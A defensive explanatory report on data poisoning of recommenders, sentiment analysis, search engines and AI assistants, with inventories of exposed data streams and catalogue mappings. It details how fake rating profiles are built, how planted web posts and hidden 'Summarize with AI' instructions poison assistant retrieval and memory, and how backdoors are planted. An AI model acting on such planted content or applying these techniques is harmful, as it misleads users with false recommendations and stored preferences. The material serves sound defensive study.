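# Data poisoning of recommender systems, sentiment analysis and search engines

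## How these services learn, and what poisoning them means

Recommender systems choose products, videos or posts for each user. Sentiment analysis software estimates whether a text expresses approval or disapproval, usually across thousands of reviews or posts at once. Search engines find and rank the documents that best match a query. All of them depend on material that strangers supply, such as ratings, clicks, reviews, links and web pages. Data poisoning means supplying false data that such a service learns from or draws on, in order to change its output. A hotel owner who posts forty glowing reviews under invented names is poisoning data. So is a supplier who publishes a made-up product test on a forum, hoping that an AI assistant will find and repeat it.

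### From outside data to output

Most research on recommenders concerns collaborative filtering, which suggests to one user what similar users liked. The raw material is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because most people have rated very little. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, set out, the system estimates the empty cells and then shows each user the items with the highest estimates. Here is a toy version, with ratings from 1 to 5:

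| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cem | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A neighbourhood method looks for the users whose ratings most resemble Ana's. Ben is the closest and gave film D a 2, so the system doesn't recommend it to Ana. Other recommenders fit a model. Matrix factorisation, for instance, gives each user and each film a short list of numbers and adjusts those numbers to reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible, typically by minimising the sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)². Every known rating affects the fit, no matter who supplied it.

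Many services have few explicit ratings and rely on users' behaviour instead. Some produce "people also viewed" lists by counting how often the same users viewed or bought two items, which is called co-visitation. The social network X ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. PPC Land reports that X's model works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, with no hand-written features.

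A sentiment classifier learns from examples. In *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014) say that an operator typically cleans the data, labels it and extracts features before training. Cleaning removes duplicates and stray markup. Labelling marks each example as positive or negative. If reviews carry star ratings, the operator can use the stars as labels, in which case strangers supply the labels as well as the text. Feature extraction turns text into numbers, such as a count of each word. Training then finds a weight for each feature. The word "refund", for example, might count against a product because it appeared mostly in angry reviews. The trained classifier scores new texts, and a report adds up the scores. Opinion spam (reviews or posts that pretend to be a genuine person's opinion) can do harm among the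 training examples or among the texts that the report counts.

A web search engine copies pages into an index, finds those that match the query, and orders them using further evidence, such as links and clicks. A page ranks higher if many others link to it, and links from well-linked pages count for more. Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, according to a passage in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A Google table called Glue also records what users clicked, what they hovered over and how long they stayed on the results page, according to Search Engine Journal.

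Some search systems also match by meaning. They turn each query and document into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A dense retriever is a search component that returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's, even if those documents share no words with the query.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search assistants usually work. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search backend retrieves candidate pages, a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes one answer from the selected passages, with citations. The user sees sources only after the system has chosen them. Many assistants also keep notes between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), these can include personal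 preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions such as a request to cite sources. An assistant that keeps notes therefore takes in outside data in three ways: through the text that trained its language model, the pages it retrieves, and its stored notes.

### What counts as poisoning

Suppose someone registers three new accounts on the film site. Each copies Ana's ratings for films A, B and C, and each gives film D a 5. If the system averages over Ana's four nearest neighbours, its estimate for film D rises from Ben's 2 to (2 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4.25, and it now recommends the film to Ana, even though the software is working as designed. The three accounts are fake profiles, which are accounts with ratings or actions made up to influence recommendations (older papers use the terms shilling or profile injection). Film D is the target item, the one the attacker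 wants to promote or demote.

In an evasion attack, unlike poisoning, the attacker alters one input so that an unaltered model misclassifies it. If a reviewer writes "terr1ble" and the sentiment classifier misses the insult, it will still classify the next review as it would have before, so the defender has no damage to the model to repair. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment.

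A poisoner uses the same forms and buttons as everyone else. Breaking into the operator's database and editing the ratings would also change the recommendations, but that is hacking, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform itself to ordinary cybersecurity. Profile pollution is a borderline case in which an attacker tampers with a genuine user's browsing history, usually through a web flaw that makes the victim's browser send requests the victim never intended. Nguyen and colleagues, who use this term, distinguish it from poisoning, partly because the need for such a flaw limits how far it can scale.

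Poisoning is harder to distinguish from ordinary attempts to get attention. Asking happy customers for reviews is legitimate, and so is search engine optimization in the sense of writing a page in the words people search for. The newer practice of generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI search assistants cite or repeat it, and it may be honest or deceptive. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish optimization from poisoning mainly by intent, and concede that the two overlap once optimizers exploit weaknesses in the system. Operators can't easily observe intent, but they can sometimes check whether a claim is false, for example by finding out whether an account's owner bought the product or whether a reported test took place.

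Material can comply with a platform's rules and still be poisoning. Liu and colleagues designed their experimental posts to stay within platform policies, yet some of the posts described a concept that the researchers had invented. Respectable parties can also be responsible for poisoning. Microsoft found real businesses hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that assistants would remember the businesses as trusted sources. The assistant then stores false information about the user, in the form of a preference that the user never expressed.

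### Where the poison sits

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to the data the operator uses to fit a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, their influence remains in the parameters, so deleting the examples has no effect on the model until the operator retrains it. Until then, the poisoning may affect every user.

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection that a search system retrieves from, without changing the model. A planted document affects only the queries that retrieve it, and removing it from the index ends its influence on later searches unless a copy is stored elsewhere.

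Memory poisoning plants false facts or preferences in what an assistant stores about a user between conversations. It usually affects one person, but it can affect every later conversation that person has with the assistant. Microsoft notes that the assistant treats the planted entries as the user's own wishes, and a user who never opens the memory settings is unlikely to notice them.

Some real systems have no fitted parameters. The neighbourhood recommender that served Ana, for example, rereads the ratings table each time it makes a recommendation. Researchers still class fake profiles in such systems as training-data poisoning. The label does little harm as long as the defender remembers that deleting the profiles ends their effect immediately.

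Several fields arrived at the problem separately, so the vocabulary is inconsistent. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, trace early hand-built attacks on recommenders to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl. In the same years, website owners were building link farms, groups of pages that exist to link to one another, which search engineers called web spam. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against email spam filters. That chronology holds only for security research, since people were already corrupting ratings and links but called it something else. Research on poisoning sentiment analysis came later. In 2014, Newell and colleagues argued that earlier attack research had relied on synthetic or pre-processed data, and they tested their own attacks on two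 Twitter datasets and one Android dataset.

Some authors therefore reserve "data poisoning" for training data. NIST does, and it classifies the poisoning of a retrieval collection as indirect prompt injection, in which third-party content steers a language model's behaviour. *Joint-GCG* (2025) uses "data poisoning" for both training-data and corpus poisoning, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also includes the poisoning of an agent's memory. Zhuang and colleagues point out that even "corpus poisoning" is used in different ways, often referring to the searched collection in search research but usually to training data elsewhere in AI.

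Liu and colleagues define corpus poisoning even more narrowly, as requiring direct write access to the collection, which excludes their own posts on public websites. This report's broader definition includes false posts that a search system picks up from the open web. Readers comparing papers need to check which definition each one uses, because a defence that cleans training data does not protect against a planted web page.

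### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

Attackers most often aim to promote an item or demote a rival's. They may also want to degrade the whole service, making its recommendations or classifications useless to everyone. Wang and colleagues associate degradation with the platform's competitors, and promotion and demotion with individual vendors.

A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker might teach a sentiment classifier to score any review containing a certain odd phrase as positive. NIST observes that backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to plant the association and then use it. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss a backdoor, because the test texts don't contain the trigger.

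Good overall accuracy is also weak evidence that a system is free of the other targeted attacks. Nguyen and colleagues note that a crude promotion campaign is easy to detect because it skews the ratings so heavily. They also describe a subtler campaign, in which the attacker promotes the target while trying to leave all other recommendations unchanged.

Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. The operator chooses the model parameters that minimise the usual error on the genuine and false data combined, and the attacker chooses the false data that will best serve the attack once the operator has fitted the model. The attacker's knowledge matters so much because the attacker has to predict the result of the operator's fitting.

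In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training data. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows none of these and can at most use the service as a customer would. The grey-box setting covers everything in between. NIST regards white-box attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the grey-box setting deserves particular attention in recommenders. A shop that displays each customer's ratings on public pages reveals part of its ratings table. An attacker who lacks the rest can build a surrogate model, an imitation of the victim's model, and compute the attack on that. The white-box setting is sometimes realistic too. Zhuang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read a retriever's parameters but not change them, and anyone can read them when the operator uses a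 publicly downloadable model.

An attacker's resources are accounts, actions per account, money and time. Fifty accounts with twenty ratings each give 1,000 false ratings. Both numbers are limited in practice, because mass registration leaves traces and a profile with hundreds of ratings stands out when genuine users rate only a few items. Prices can be low. Liu and colleagues paid a commercial GEO service $14 and got 13 public posts. The time needed depends on the service. False ratings may not take effect until the next training run, and in the same researchers' experiments, the assistants that cited a new post took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so.

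### Measuring an attack

The poison rate is the share of all profiles, examples or documents that the attacker supplied. If an attacker adds 50 fake profiles to 950 genuine ones, the rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. The rate can differ greatly depending on the unit counted. If each genuine user has rated 100 items and each fake profile 20, the attacker controls 5% of the profiles but only 1,000 / 96,000, or about 1%, of the ratings. In an experiment on assistant memory, *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that 360 planted memories made up roughly 1.2% of the store, which implies a store of about 30,000 entries.

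Hit rate at k is the share of genuine users whose top k recommendations include the target item. If the target appeared in the top ten for 19 of the 950 genuine users before the attack and for 190 afterwards, the hit rate at 10 rose from 2% to 20%. The figure from before the attack is needed for comparison because a popular film would reach many lists without an attack.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended output appears, so 84 successes in 200 test queries is a rate of 42%. The definition of success depends on the system being tested. Zhuang and colleagues count a query as poisoned when their planted document appears in the top ten results. Against one retriever that reads documents as images, a single planted document did so for 41.9% of queries. An assistant can also retrieve a planted text without acting on it. *A Survey on Agentic Security*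 cites an attack that poisoned under 0.1% of entries and had a success rate of 81.2% at the retrieval stage and 62.6% end to end.

NIST says that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods. For example, a 40% success rate is much more worrying if the attacker knew nothing about the model than if the attacker knew its parameters.

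## Listing where a service learns from outsiders

To find out whether a service can be poisoned, its operator should first list every stream of data that someone outside the organisation can write to. Some streams are forms, such as a star rating or a review box. Others are by-products of ordinary use, such as the log of which search results people clicked. The operator then asks six questions about each stream:

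1. Who can write to it? The answer may be anyone with a browser, registered users, paying customers or a few suppliers under contract.
2. What does an account cost? The price includes money, time and whatever the operator demands at registration, such as a phone number or a purchase.
3. How long does the data take to have an effect? If false ratings change recommendations within minutes, nobody has time to check them first.
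4. Does the effect reach one user or all of them?
5. Does the label, such as "positive" for a review or "spam" for an email, also come from outsiders?
6. Can the operator withdraw the data later? That takes a record of who supplied what, and a way to undo its influence.

Attackers can buy accounts rather than register each one by hand, so the cost of an account is easy to overestimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written by one of Gmail's defenders, describes forums where sellers routinely trade accounts and IP addresses. Bursztein attributes much of this trade to the limits services place on each account, which give attackers a reason to collect many.

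The question about labels matters because an attacker who controls them can simply attach the wrong answer to a few examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which outsiders supply the examples but someone else labels them. These attacks are harder to mount but still possible.

The table gives typical answers for ten common streams. A particular service may differ on any of them.

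| Stream | Who can write | Cost of entry | Delay | Reach | Label from outsiders? | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Registered users, sometimes only buyers | An account, perhaps a purchase | None, or until retraining | Potentially all users | Yes, the rating is the label | Delete, then retrain any fitted model |
| Clicks and watch time | Often anyone, even without an account | Almost nothing per action | Minutes, or until retraining | Potentially all users | Yes, the action counts as approval | Hard if only totals are kept |
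| Item descriptions | Sellers and creators | A seller account | Until indexing or retraining | Users shown related items | Often, if sellers choose the category | Edit or delist, then retrain if needed |
| Reviews | Registered users, sometimes only buyers | An account, perhaps a purchase | Often none | Everyone who sees the item or a report on it | Yes, if stars serve as labels | Delete and recount, then retrain any classifier |
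| Social posts | Anyone with an account | An account | Until the next collection | Everyone who uses the resulting report | Sometimes, through likes or hashtags | Delete and recount |
| Links | Anyone who can publish a page | A free page or a domain | Until the next crawl | Everyone whose query involves the linked page | Yes, a link counts as a vote | Ignore the link in ranking |
| Page text | Anyone who can publish a page | A free page or a domain | Until the next crawl | Users with matching queries | Usually no | Remove from the index |
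| Search queries | Anyone | Almost nothing | Until suggestions or rankings update | Users with similar queries | Yes, when paired with clicks | Hard without session records |
| Retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post | A free post or a domain | Hours to days | Users whose questions retrieve the page | No label needed | Block the page and delete copies |
| Assistant memory | Anyone whose link or text reaches the assistant | One successful contact per victim | Often none | Usually one user | No label needed | The user deletes the entry |

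Wang and colleagues count the text and images of items as part of a recommender's training data, alongside clicks and likes. A seller may therefore change recommendations by altering an item's description, without creating any fake profiles. Descriptions are easy to overlook as training data because they seem to be there just for shoppers to read.

The operator should also ask how long the service keeps using click data. Navboost has a 13-month window, so a false click that gets past Google's filters could contribute to rankings for more than a year. An entry in an assistant's memory could last until the user deletes it, which Microsoft says most assistants allow.

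### The same weakness in other services

Many other services learn from the public, and their history gives some idea of what attackers try. In several well-known cases, though, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw.

Email services train spam filters partly on users' reports, so a user who presses "not spam" supplies a training label. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues date a series of attacks on Gmail to about 2016 and describe attackers sending millions of emails, so the two accounts may concern different campaigns. Both show that spammers tried to poison the filter on a large scale, but neither measures how much extra spam got through.

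In a 2008 laboratory attack, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack messages contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to reject genuine messages. The attackers knew the algorithm and the training data, which real spammers usually don't. But they didn't need to supply false labels, because the attack messages entered training as spam.

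Some companies take the precaution of labeling training data themselves. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, one of Kaspersky's spam models learns from message headers labeled by the company's own anti-spam engine. This blocks the kind of false report that Bursztein describes, but senders still choose what the model learns from.

Traffic maps infer congestion from the movement of phones. In the video *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulls a handcart containing 99 phones along a nearly empty street, and Google Maps displays a traffic jam. The video is Weckert's own record of a performance, not a controlled experiment. It shows a false reading of current conditions, which would presumably clear once the phones had left, rather than lasting damage to a trained model. The performance still counts as poisoning by this report's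 definition, because the map based its output on false data and every driver looking at that street would have seen the result.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is probably the most cited case. Ingram (2016) reported that it was soon posting racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions. At the time, Microsoft attributed the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack and say the bot updated in real time and was taken down in less than 24 hours.

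Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* attributes many of the messages to users exploiting a "repeat" function. Tay didn't need to learn anything to echo a sentence on command, so those messages aren't evidence of poisoning. PromptRiskDB, which republishes an account from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, claims that the repeated messages also skewed Tay's data and that the bot later used such language unprompted with innocent users. If true, that would be poisoning. There is strong evidence that strangers could control what Tay said, but weaker evidence that they changed what it had learned.

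The malware case involves VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and many antivirus products classify them. Security companies can train detectors on these files and verdicts. In an incident recorded by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers found that someone had generated many altered versions of one ransomware program. Some wouldn't run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the same ransomware family, so the uploader obtained misleading labels without supplying any. The record shows that bad examples entered a shared pool, but not whether any detector later missed real ransomware or blocked harmless files because of them.

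An outsider starts with partial control of the training data when a service keeps updating on new material from the public, as Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal did. Vassilev and colleagues cite all three as examples, yet argue that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. For an outsider to such a service, the difficulty is supplying enough false material and getting it past the filters.

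### Bought and borrowed inputs

Operators also use data and models assembled by other organisations. Inventories tend to omit these because they arrive as files from a supplier, with no form or button as a reminder that people contributed to them. The operator should ask the supplier the same questions, starting with who could add to or change the source before the supplier collected it.

A service can learn from outsiders through scraped datasets. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses and leave each user to download the contents. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what is there. The user may then download something different from the harmless page the publisher examined. An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers both new datasets and altered copies of well-known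 ones.

Outsiders can influence even a private dataset, since operators often hire other companies to label it. MITRE's *Data* identifies this as an opportunity for an attacker to change the labels even if the texts are genuine. An operator who has collected every review under strict rules should therefore still record who labeled each one as positive or negative.

An operator who uses a pretrained model also depends on the data its makers trained it on. Few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so the operator may be unable to answer several of the six questions. "Unknown" is then the right entry in the inventory. The model file may also be malicious. In a researchers' exercise described by PromptRiskDB, an altered model was available on the sharing site Hugging Face, under a name similar to the original's,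 until the researchers disclosed what they had done and the site disabled it.

Public benchmarks belong on the list whenever they influence the choice of training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that data offered to improve a benchmark score can raise the score and also plant a backdoor.

A shop with few reviews may import them through a third-party feed from a manufacturer or a partner site. It then adopts that site's registration rules, so if the site accepts anonymous reviews, the shop in effect does too, however strict its own form is. The feed may also omit account names or timestamps, leaving the shop unable to find other reviews by a person it has caught cheating.

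### Where the standard catalogues place poisoning

Security teams often need to match their findings to a standard list. Besides the NIST taxonomy, two lists are in common use. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes ranked lists of software risks, including separate ones for machine learning, language-model applications and AI agents. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which is still updated, catalogues attackers' techniques against AI systems and labels them Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized according to how far attacks have progressed towards real use.

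| Where poison enters | NIST taxonomy | OWASP lists | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), targeted poisoning (.024), backdoor poisoning (.023) | Data Poisoning Attack (ML02:2023), Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04:2025) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
| A searched collection | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
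| Assistant memory | No separate class | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) |
| A borrowed dataset | Data poisoning, under supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05) | Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) | Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019), Data (AML.T0010.002) |
| A borrowed model | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |

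These categories are useful for reporting a problem and discussing it with other teams, but less useful for finding the streams. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, for instance, mentions two routes, a compromised supplier and an attacker who already has access to the system. A customer who writes false reviews through the normal form doesn't fit either description well. The entry also describes damage that a trigger activates later, but a campaign of false ratings usually needs no trigger.

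The entry for borrowed models is broader. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers direct changes to a model's parameters as well as training on poisoned data, and notes that the fault may be confined to one topic. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059) adds a motive that a team concerned with rankings might not consider. An attacker may contaminate data simply to destroy trust in it and make its owner waste effort correcting it.

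In June 2025 NIST announced an error in the index of attacks on page x of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so it is safer to copy NIST's numbers from the body of the document.

### A worked inventory

Larkmarket is a fictional marketplace for household goods. It has reviews, "also viewed" lists, site search and a shopping assistant. Its managers worry about fake reviews, so they only let customers review items they have bought. An inventory of the ways Larkmarket learns from outsiders lists eight data streams.

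The "also viewed" lists use co-visitation within each session, and visitors need no account. Larkmarket rebuilds the lists every night and keeps only the totals. Site search matches queries to sellers' descriptions, and a ranking model learns each month from queries and the clicks that follow. The assistant answers from item descriptions, reviews and pages on the open web, and it stores customers' preferences. It turns text into embeddings with a model Larkmarket downloaded two years ago. To fill gaps, Larkmarket also imports reviews every day from a partner site where anyone can post.

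A simple score helps rank the places where a service learns from outsiders. Each answer gets 0, 1 or 2 points, with 2 for the most exposed. Under "who can write", for example, 0 means a few contracted parties, 1 means customers or sellers, and 2 means anyone. Under "reach", 0 means one user, 1 means users concerned with a particular item or query, and 2 means nearly everyone. Under "withdrawal", 0 means that deleting the false data ends its effect promptly, and 2 means that Larkmarket can't separate the false data from the rest.

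| Stream | Who | Cost | Delay | Reach | Label | Withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views behind "also viewed" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Partner's reviews | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Search queries and clicks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Larkmarket's own reviews | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Item descriptions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Web pages retrieved | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
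| Assistant memory | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Downloaded embedding model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Larkmarket's own reviews, the managers' main concern, rank joint fourth. The purchase rule makes each one cost money, and staff can delete a bad review and recalculate the average. The partner's feed removes much of that protection, because someone who wants to praise a toaster can post on the partner's site for free and wait a day for the review to reach Larkmarket. Product views rank highest because they are free, take effect overnight and are kept only as a total, so nobody can remove individual views later. Keeping session records for a few weeks would lower the withdrawal score even before Larkmarket built a detector.

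The scores measure how easily outsiders can write to a stream, not the harm that follows, and a difference of one point means little. An irrelevant kettle on an "also viewed" list is a nuisance, but an unsafe heater recommended by the assistant could injure someone. Larkmarket should estimate the possible harm separately and look first at streams that rank high on either scale. The embedding model deserves attention despite its score of 3, because a fault in it could affect every search by the assistant, and replacing it would mean recalculating every stored embedding.

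### How an inventory goes wrong

Inventories often omit feedback loops, in which a service's output influences the data it learns from next. Suppose 200 false views place a blender on the "also viewed" list for a popular kettle. Each week 5,000 genuine shoppers see the list and 4% click on the blender, which adds 200 genuine views a week, or 800 after four weeks. Even if Larkmarket had kept the records it needed to delete the false views, the 800 genuine ones would remain and might keep the blender on the list. An inventory should therefore show which outputs feed which inputs, so that whoever cleans up the data also looks for data that the poison produced indirectly.

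Larkmarket's team could also have missed the partner's feed if it had listed only the forms on its own website. It would then have assumed that the purchase rule protected all reviews. A team can avoid this mistake by working backwards from each output. For example, tracing every number that goes into the star average on a product page would reveal the partner's feed.

Operators easily overlook complaint buttons because they think of them as a defence. Bursztein warns that attackers will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content, and describes a black-market post on using Google to take out a competitor. If a marketplace automatically hides listings after enough complaints, sellers can use complaints to hide one another's goods. If it then trains a fraud detector on those complaints, the detector learns from labels supplied by outsiders.

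The detector may learn from outsiders even without complaints. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial equipment and retrain on signals collected during operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector later classifies a real attack as normal. A marketplace that retrains its fraud detector on last month's traffic faces a similar risk and should list that traffic as a stream.

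A single row can also hide several uses of the same data. Larkmarket's reviews feed a star average, which staff can correct in minutes, and the assistant, which might copy a claim from a review into a customer's stored preferences. Deleting the review would correct the average but leave the copied claim in place. Microsoft describes a related problem, in which an assistant that has stored a website as authoritative may also trust comments that strangers post there. It is safer to have a separate row for each combination of writer and use, each with its own answer about withdrawal.

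Inventories also go out of date, because new features often bring new streams. Bursztein observes that attackers are quick to probe new features. If Larkmarket later lets its assistant read customers' emails to track deliveries, anyone who knows a customer's address can write to the assistant. The team should add a row for email before the feature launches, while the team can still decide what the assistant may learn from an email.

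## Recommenders: fake profiles, ratings and visits

A fake profile that only gives the target item a top rating usually has no effect, because an account that shares no ratings with Ana can't count as one of her neighbours. So the attacker has to decide what else each account should rate. By 2005 researchers had described several patterns for doing this by hand, which differ mainly in how much the attacker needs to know.

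### What goes into a fake profile

A fake profile has up to three parts. The first is the target item, which gets the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. The second is a few selected items, which the attacker picks because many users, or users of a particular kind, like them. The rest are filler items, which give the account enough ratings to overlap with those of genuine users.

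Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two patterns that have no selected items. In the random attack, every filler gets a random rating close to the average of all ratings on the site, which was 3.6 out of 5 on MovieLens, the film site that supplied their data. In the average attack, each filler gets a rating close to that item's own average. The profile then matches common taste and resembles those of more users. The attacker needs the average for every filler, which MovieLens and many other sites display.

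*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) describes two attacks that use selected items. In the bandwagon attack, the fake profiles give top ratings to best-sellers, which are selected because many genuine users have rated them too. The attacker can find these on any best-seller list. The segment attack targets one group, such as readers of children's fantasy, and gives top ratings to that group's favourites. It worked best when the filler items got the lowest rating.

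Other patterns require information that outsiders rarely have. O'Mahony and colleagues, who did some of the earliest experiments, copied whole profiles of genuine users and added a high rating for the target. Mobasher and colleagues tried building profiles around the known favourites of a single user. An operator can use both patterns to test the worst case.

| Pattern | Selected items | Fillers | What the attacker must know | Recommenders it moves |
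|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Near the site's overall average | The overall average and spread | User-based, less strongly than the average attack |
| Average | None | Near each item's own average | The average of each filler | User-based strongly, item-based much less |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, top rating | Near the site's overall average | Which items are popular | User-based |
| Segment | A group's favourites, top rating | Lowest rating | What the group likes | Item-based, for users in that group |

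### How false neighbours change a prediction

User-based recommenders, the kind that served Ana, usually compare each neighbour's rating with that neighbour's own mean, because people use the scale differently:

prediction = user's mean + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean)] / Σ similarity

Suppose a user's mean rating is 3.5, and four genuine neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, rated the target item one point below their own means. The predicted rating is 3.5 + (4 × 0.5 × −1) / (4 × 0.5) = 2.5, so the item stays off the user's recommendation list.

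If an attacker adds four fake neighbours of equal similarity, each of whom rated the target 1.5 above their mean, the top of the fraction becomes −2 + 3 = 1 and the bottom becomes 8 × 0.5 = 4. The prediction rises to 3.5 + 1/4 = 3.75. If the system used only the four closest neighbours and the fake ones were slightly closer, they would displace all the genuine ones and the prediction would be 5.

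The result depends heavily on how many genuine neighbours have rated the target. The same four fake neighbours raise the prediction to 4.5 if there is one genuine neighbour instead of four, but only to 3.0 if there are sixteen. New items are therefore the most exposed, and they are often the ones a seller most wants to promote. Lam and Riedl also found in their user-based tests that the less popular a film was, the more an attack increased its appearances in recommendation lists.

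How similar fake accounts are to real users matters as much as the number of fake accounts. Practical systems reduce similarity scores based on few shared ratings. If a system scales scores down in proportion below 50 shared ratings, a similarity of 0.8 from ten shared ratings counts as 0.16. Lam and Riedl avoided this reduction by having each fake profile rate every film on the site.

### Why item-based systems resist some attacks

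An item-based recommender predicts a user's rating of a target item by averaging the user's own ratings of similar items, weighted by their similarity to the target. An attacker can't change those ratings, only the similarities between items.

Suppose a user gave film X a 5 and film Y a 2. If the target film's similarity to X is 0.2 and to Y is 0.6, its predicted rating for that user is (0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 2.75. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction rises to (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / 1.0 = 4.4, even though the user's own ratings are the same.

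The segment attack produces this kind of change. The usual similarity measure subtracts each user's mean from their ratings and multiplies the results for the two items. If a fake profile with a mean of 3 gives the target and film X a 5 each, both ratings are 2 above the mean, which adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the numerator of their similarity. If it gives film Y a 1, that rating is 2 below the mean, which adds 2 × −2 = −4 to the numerator for the target and Y. Each such profile makes the target more similar to the group's favourites and less similar to everything else. Random and average profiles contain no consistent link between the target and particular films, which explains much of their weakness here.

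### What the experiments measured

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 ratings by 7,463 MovieLens users. They chose 22 target films, from an unrated release to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles. They counted how many target films appeared in a user's top 40 recommendations, because half the searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table shows their promotion attacks with 100 profiles. The "after" figures in the last column are calculated from the percentage increases they report.

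| Recommender | Attack | Average rise in predicted rating | Target films in a user's top 40, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57, then about 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57, then about 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24, then about 0.8 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24, then about 0.5 |

The item-based system was much more resistant, which is partly why Lam and Riedl recommend it. But its two rows show why an operator should measure recommendation lists as well as predicted ratings. The random attack barely changed the predictions yet more than tripled the target films' appearances in the lists, while the average attack changed the predictions more but had less effect on the lists. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests. The average error rose by at most 0.023 of a rating point, so an operator who watched only that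 number could easily have missed the attack.

The fake profiles made up just 1.3% of all profiles but supplied about a quarter of all the ratings, because each one rated all 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. However, Mobasher and colleagues later reported that average and bandwagon attacks can still succeed against user-based systems when the profiles rate only a small subset of the fillers.

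The advantage of item-based systems was also narrower than it first seemed. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), Mobasher and colleagues ran simulations and found both user-based and item-based systems highly vulnerable to specific attacks, so an operator learns little from testing an item-based system with random profiles alone. Hybrids, which combine collaborative filtering with another method, may be more robust.

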